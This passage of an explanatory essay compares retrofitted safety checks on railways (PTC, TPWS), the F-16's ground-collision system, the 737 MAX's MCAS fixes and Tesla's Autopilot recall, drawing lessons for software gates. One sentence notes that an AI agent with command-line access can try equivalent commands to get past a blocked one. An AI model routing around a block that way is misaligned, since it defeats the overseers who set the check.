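The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced on 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, that PTC was running on every required line. Running it then became a permanent expense. GAO's *Commuter Rail* (2024) surveyed the 29 public commuter railroads that had to install it, and 26 replied. PTC was an overlay on an older signalling system at 25 of them, and 12 of those said this made PTC costs very hard to separate from their other costs. The same workers often maintain both systems. One railroad considered recording their time in more detail but had found that more detailed job codes tend to be less accurate.

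Among the 17 railroads that could give complete estimates, PTC took between less than 1% and 12% of operating budgets in 2022, with a median of about 4%. Fifteen of the 17 expected the cost to rise by 2025. Many found future costs hard to predict because only one company made the parts they needed, or because they did not know when the software would need replacing. These estimates may not represent the railroads that could not provide them, but they suggest that a company adding a gate to old software should track the gate's running costs separately from the first day, when doing so is easiest.

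Railroads also have to switch PTC off sometimes. Federal rules in the eCFR require them to do so when the risk is lowest, give seven days' notice of planned work and restore the system without undue delay. In its 2024 proposal, *Positive Train Control Systems*, the Federal Railroad Administration found that its rules still did not adequately cover temporary outages, such as when PTC fails to start or a railroad turns it off for repairs. The proposal came almost four years after the system was complete, which suggests that designers of a check can easily overlook the periods when it is not running.

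### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Railways can choose where to put checks with more confidence than software companies can. Britain had about 31,000 signals, and engineers could list them all. A junction that was dangerous in 1997 was probably still dangerous in 2003. In software, a new command can appear overnight and become the riskiest route in the system, so a company that protects only its riskiest routes needs to reassess the risks much more often.

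Software is also much quicker to change. Once the refund gate is running, its engineers can correct a rule on every route in minutes, whereas British engineers had to visit thousands of signals. But a software mistake can spread just as quickly, as it did when Google's new quota check crashed around the world, while a badly placed transmitter affects only the trains that pass it.

The biggest difference is that TPWS makes a simpler check. It depends only on whether a signal is red and how fast a train is moving, and stopping the train is nearly always safe. A refund gate may need the payment, the warehouse's records and the customer's messages, and refusing a refund can harm someone who is owed money. Drivers have only a few ways to get past TPWS, and the industry could redesign the cab to remove some of them. An AI agent with command-line access can try many commands that have the same effect,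 so blocking one may not prevent the harm.

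## How safety software was added to aircraft and cars in service

Unlike a train, an aircraft cannot stop when something goes wrong, and a car that brakes for no reason on a motorway can cause a crash. Safety software for aircraft and cars therefore has to take over some of the steering or keep a person attentive. The US Air Force gave its F-16 fighters software that takes control when they are about to hit the ground. Boeing added software to an old airliner design. The software pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, which led to two crashes that killed 346 people. Tesla sent about two million cars an update meant to keep drivers attentive, and the US car safety regulator then investigated whether it worked.

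### The F-16's ground-collision system

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they lose consciousness in a tight turn or misjudge their height. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to such crashes. Research into automatic recovery began in the 1980s, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, serious work on a usable system began in early 2007. The Air Force started fielding the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in 2014.

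Doby (2014), in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*, describes the data it uses and the manoeuvre it flies. In outline, it repeats these steps throughout a flight:

1. It uses the aircraft's position and velocity to predict the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
2. It compares that path with a digital map of the terrain.
3. If the path clears the ground by a safe margin, it does nothing.
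4. If the margin is about to disappear, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

The height needed depends heavily on speed and dive angle. An aircraft diving at speed *v* and angle θ, with a net upward acceleration *a* and a roll that takes time *t*, loses roughly

h = vt sin θ + (v²/a)(1 − cos θ)

before it levels out. At 250 metres per second, with an acceleration of four times gravity and a one-second roll, it loses about 340 metres from a 30-degree dive and 1,010 metres from a 60-degree dive. (These are illustrative values, not the Air Force's.) Waiting one more second in the steeper dive would use up another 217 metres, so the system cannot ask the pilot for approval.

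Trombetta's *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* describes a version with several possible escape paths. In a valley, for example, an aircraft may still be able to turn when it is too late to pull up.

### Why preventing collisions comes last

The system's designers ranked its requirements in this order:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot.
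3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

The FAA VAIL Project explains that the first rule can mean switching the system off. If the system cannot verify its readings of the aircraft's orientation, it does not act (it "fails open", in the terms used for software gates), because a recovery based on a wrong reading could fly a healthy aircraft into the ground.

Under the second rule, the system should activate only when required to prevent a ground collision, as the Air Force's Air Combat Command puts it. This is difficult in a fighter because pilots dive at the ground on purpose. A test engineer quoted by Airforce Technology says the designers made sure the system would not interfere with low-level flights or strafing, in which a pilot dives to fire at targets on the ground.

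Ranking the avoidance of false activations above the avoidance of crashes can save more pilots, because pilots will switch off a system they cannot trust. Suppose a sensitive version would prevent 98% of ground collisions, but false activations lead pilots to turn it off on a fifth of flights. It would then prevent only about 78%. A version that acted later and prevented 90% would save more pilots if they always left it on.

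The designers of the automatic ground collision avoidance system had to work out what pilots would regard as a false activation. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* describes developing the criteria with a pilot-activated recovery system, in which the pilot decides when the aircraft should recover. An automatic recovery is a nuisance if it starts before a competent pilot would want one, so it has to start later than that, but early enough to miss the ground.

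In 1998, a joint US and Swedish team flew more than 350 test manoeuvres in 29 flights, partly to find out where an automatic system might interfere with tactical flying. In a later series, testers flew 141 hours and made about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The last flight crossed the canyons and peaks of the Sierra Nevada. After the system entered service, the same test squadron checked fixes for problems found in the field, the magazine reports.

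### Older F-16s and the number of pilots saved

Auto GCAS was a software update for F-16s of the Block 40 and Block 50 production versions, which have digital flight-control computers. Earlier F-16s have analogue computers, which could not run Auto GCAS without new hardware. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) sets out a design for these aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes completed flight tests on the older Block 30 and an expected introduction in 2020, about six years after the newer aircraft received the system. An organisation may face a similar delay if its oldest programs, which often have the fewest protections, cannot run a new check.

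Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, now credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. One of those pilots was a trainee who lost consciousness during a manoeuvre. Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the trainee later met the engineers and test pilots who had worked on the system.

These saves are unusually direct evidence because there is little doubt that an aircraft diving with an unconscious pilot would have crashed if the software had not pulled it up. But the figure excludes any crashes the system failed to prevent, so it cannot confirm the Air Force Research Laboratory's estimate that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these deaths. Even if the system had worked in all 12 emergencies it had faced, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be about 22%.

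### The 737 MAX and its single sensor

The 737 MAX is a version of an airliner that first flew in the 1960s. Its engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit further forward, which tends to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

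MCAS acted when a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, which can cause a stall. The aircraft had two of these angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor read too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and it could do so again a few seconds after the pilots corrected it. This happened on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019.

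Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter unwanted stabiliser movement. US accident investigators later criticised this assumption because the faulty sensor also set off several other warnings, and Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to all of them at once. As with an approval gate, safety depended on a person making the right decision under pressure.

The first official fix also relied on pilots. The FAA required a change to the flight manual describing what to do if the stabiliser moved by itself. The software stayed the same, and the Ethiopian aircraft crashed less than five months after the Lion Air crash. According to Ethiopia's investigators, its crew switched off the motor that moved the stabiliser but then could not turn the stabiliser back by hand. The FAA ordered the aircraft type grounded on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash (FAA,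 2020).

### What the 2020 directive changed

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again 20 months later. Its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required new flight-control and display software, revised crew procedures, and a change to the stabiliser wiring. According to Aviation Today (2020), each aircraft also needed an angle-of-attack sensor test and a flight to check that it was ready for service.

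The new MCAS compares both sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they disagree by too much. It can push the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always counter it by pulling back on the control column.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each sensor gives a dangerously high reading on one flight in 100,000. Software that uses one sensor would act wrongly just as often. Software that needs both to agree would act wrongly on one flight in 10 billion, if the sensors' faults were independent. MCAS would switch off on about one flight in 50,000, when the sensors disagreed, which is reasonable because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. However, ice or a maintenance mistake could affect both sensors, so the limit on how far MCAS can move the stabiliser still matters.

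The display software turned on an alert that tells pilots when the two sensors disagree. Aviation Today describes this alert as an option that airlines could buy on earlier MAX aircraft. Boeing said in 2019 that it had meant the alert to be standard, but that the software made it work only with a separate optional display. Airlines that had not bought the display could therefore believe they had a working alert when they did not.

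American Machinist's *FAA Directs New Inspections for 737 MAX Operators* describes a later order to inspect 72 US aircraft, out of 389 worldwide, for a possible hidden failure in the flight-control system. Such a failure could have made the aircraft harder to control if combined with another failure or unusual manoeuvres. The 20-month review had evidently not found every problem, though this does not show that the new MCAS was faulty.

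### The changes Congress required

The FAA approved the MAX under its rule for changes to existing designs, and the MAX kept an older cockpit warning system. In December 2020, Congress barred the FAA, starting two years later, from approving new airliner designs without a modern system that ranks warnings by urgency. Two more versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, were still awaiting approval when the ban took effect.

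Congress exempted them in December 2022 but required two additions across the MAX family:

- **A further source of angle-of-attack data.** The aircraft calculates the angle from other measurements. With two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but not always determine which is wrong, and a third value can help to settle it.
- **A way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.** Pilots could then deal with a faulty sensor without a continuous false alarm.

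Airlines must fit both to existing aircraft within three years of the FAA's approval of the MAX 10. The FAA had not approved it by the end of 2025, so the three years had not begun. If approval came in late 2026, airlines would have until late 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash. Tying the deadline to the MAX 10 lets Boeing develop one design for every version, but a delay to the MAX 10 also delays a safety improvement to aircraft already carrying passengers.

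### Tesla's recall of two million cars

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, with automatic steering. The driver must keep watching the road and take over when necessary. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, investigated whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers attentive.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) analyzes 956 crashes. NHTSA set aside 489 for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver being at fault. The remaining 467 included at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a role. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot gave drivers a lot of confidence but had weak controls for keeping them involved.

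Tesla agreed to a recall in December 2023 and sent the remedy to cars over the air. It had five parts:

- An optional setting lets drivers turn on Autopilot with one pull of a lever instead of two. With this setting, a driver who accidentally overrides the steering also turns off cruise control, and the car slows noticeably.
- Away from highways, the car checks attention more strictly as it approaches traffic lights and stop signs.
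- It monitors the driver more closely just after Autopilot is switched on.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings lose the use of Autopilot for a week.
- On two models, the warnings are larger and higher on the screen.

Tesla delivered the remedy quickly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 1,821,966 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (90%) had it by Tesla's first report on 1 May 2024, and almost 99% had it by January 2026.

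### Why NHTSA reopened the question

NHTSA opened its query into the remedy on 25 April 2024, the same day it closed the original investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists crashes in updated cars and early test results as the main reasons. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, sorts the 20 crashes the agency had found into the same three types as before.

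| Type of crash | Before the remedy | In cars with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Car hit something ahead | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver accidentally turned off the steering | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

The proportions are almost identical, so there is no sign that the remedy worked especially well against one type of crash. It could still have reduced all three types equally, and 20 crashes are too few to rule out fairly large differences between them. The figures also omit the number of miles driven with Autopilot, so nobody can tell from them whether crashes became rarer.

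In tests with the driver-monitoring camera covered, NHTSA's engineers could find no difference between the old and new software in when warnings started. A driver who wants to avoid the check can cover the camera, but the result does not show that the remedy failed when the camera could see the driver.

The single-pull setting, one of the remedy's five parts, was also off by default in cars that received the remedy over the air, and drivers could change it while driving. Tesla's 99% figure therefore includes cars whose owners never turned the setting on.

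Later changes make the remedy harder to assess. Tesla altered the sensitivity of the new attention checks after release and sent out separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turning lanes. If wet-road crashes fell, the separate update might be the reason. NHTSA asked Tesla why the recall had not included these updates.

Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* quotes Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, as arguing that Tesla had done as little as it thought the regulator would accept. The opt-in setting partly supports that criticism, but in its letter NHTSA requests evidence and does not conclude that the remedy is inadequate.

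In August 2024, NHTSA gave Tesla more time to answer part of the information request letter (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01*, 2024). The query appears to remain open more than two and a half years after it began, with no published finding on whether the remedy works.

### Comparing the three retrofits

| | F-16 | Redesigned 737 MAX | Tesla recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to intervene | Takes control of the aircraft, but the pilot can override it | Pushes the nose down once per event, within limits | Warns the driver and can suspend Autopilot |
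| Protection against false interventions | Acts at the last moment and switches off if it cannot verify its data | Switches off if two sensors disagree | Tesla has adjusted the sensitivity of some checks |
| Testing before release | About 1,600 automatic recoveries in one series of tests | A 20-month review, then a check of each aircraft | NHTSA asked Tesla for its test evidence after release |
| Evidence after release | 12 aircraft saved, with no published miss rate | Return to service, followed by inspections for another possible fault | 20 crashes in updated cars within about four months |

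Software that can take control needs a reliable way to detect that its own data is wrong. The F-16's designers made this part of their first rule, whereas Boeing added a comparison between sensors only after two crashes. The problem also affects cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns whether Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system, fails to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. In March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to a more detailed stage of investigation, covering about 2.4 million cars.

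False interventions in cars can take years to assess. In July 2026, NHTSA closed a 2022 investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). Tesla had sent out an update in early 2022. TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026) gives 300 reports when the investigation opened, 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Such a large fall suggests that the braking became less common, although some owners may have got used to it and stopped reporting it.

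A recall also failed to stop Waymo's driverless taxis from passing stopped school buses. Waymo completed the remedy on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a query into it because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after that date. Without the distance driven before and after, the comparison doesn't show whether the rate of incidents fell.

### Measuring whether an update works

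A manufacturer that can update cars remotely could learn much more from each release by using a form of staged rollout, sending the update to a random half of its cars first and to the rest three months later. Suppose that in those three months the cars without the update had 30 relevant crashes and the others had 15. If the update made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance only about 4% of the time. If the counts were 6 and 3 instead, it would appear about half the time, so detecting an effect on rare crashes requires a large fleet or a longer trial.

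Half the drivers would wait three months for a safety fix. That delay would be hard to defend for a fault like the one in MCAS, where the danger was severe and the cause well understood. It is easier to defend for a new kind of warning that might have no effect or might annoy drivers into covering the camera.

Even without a planned trial, Tesla's update reached cars at different times. About 96,000 more cars received it between the May and July 2024 reports. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly Autopilot mileage with and without the remedy, which would allow a comparison of crash rates. Owners who install updates late may drive differently from those who install them at once, so the comparison would be weaker than a randomized one, but much more informative than the number of cars updated.
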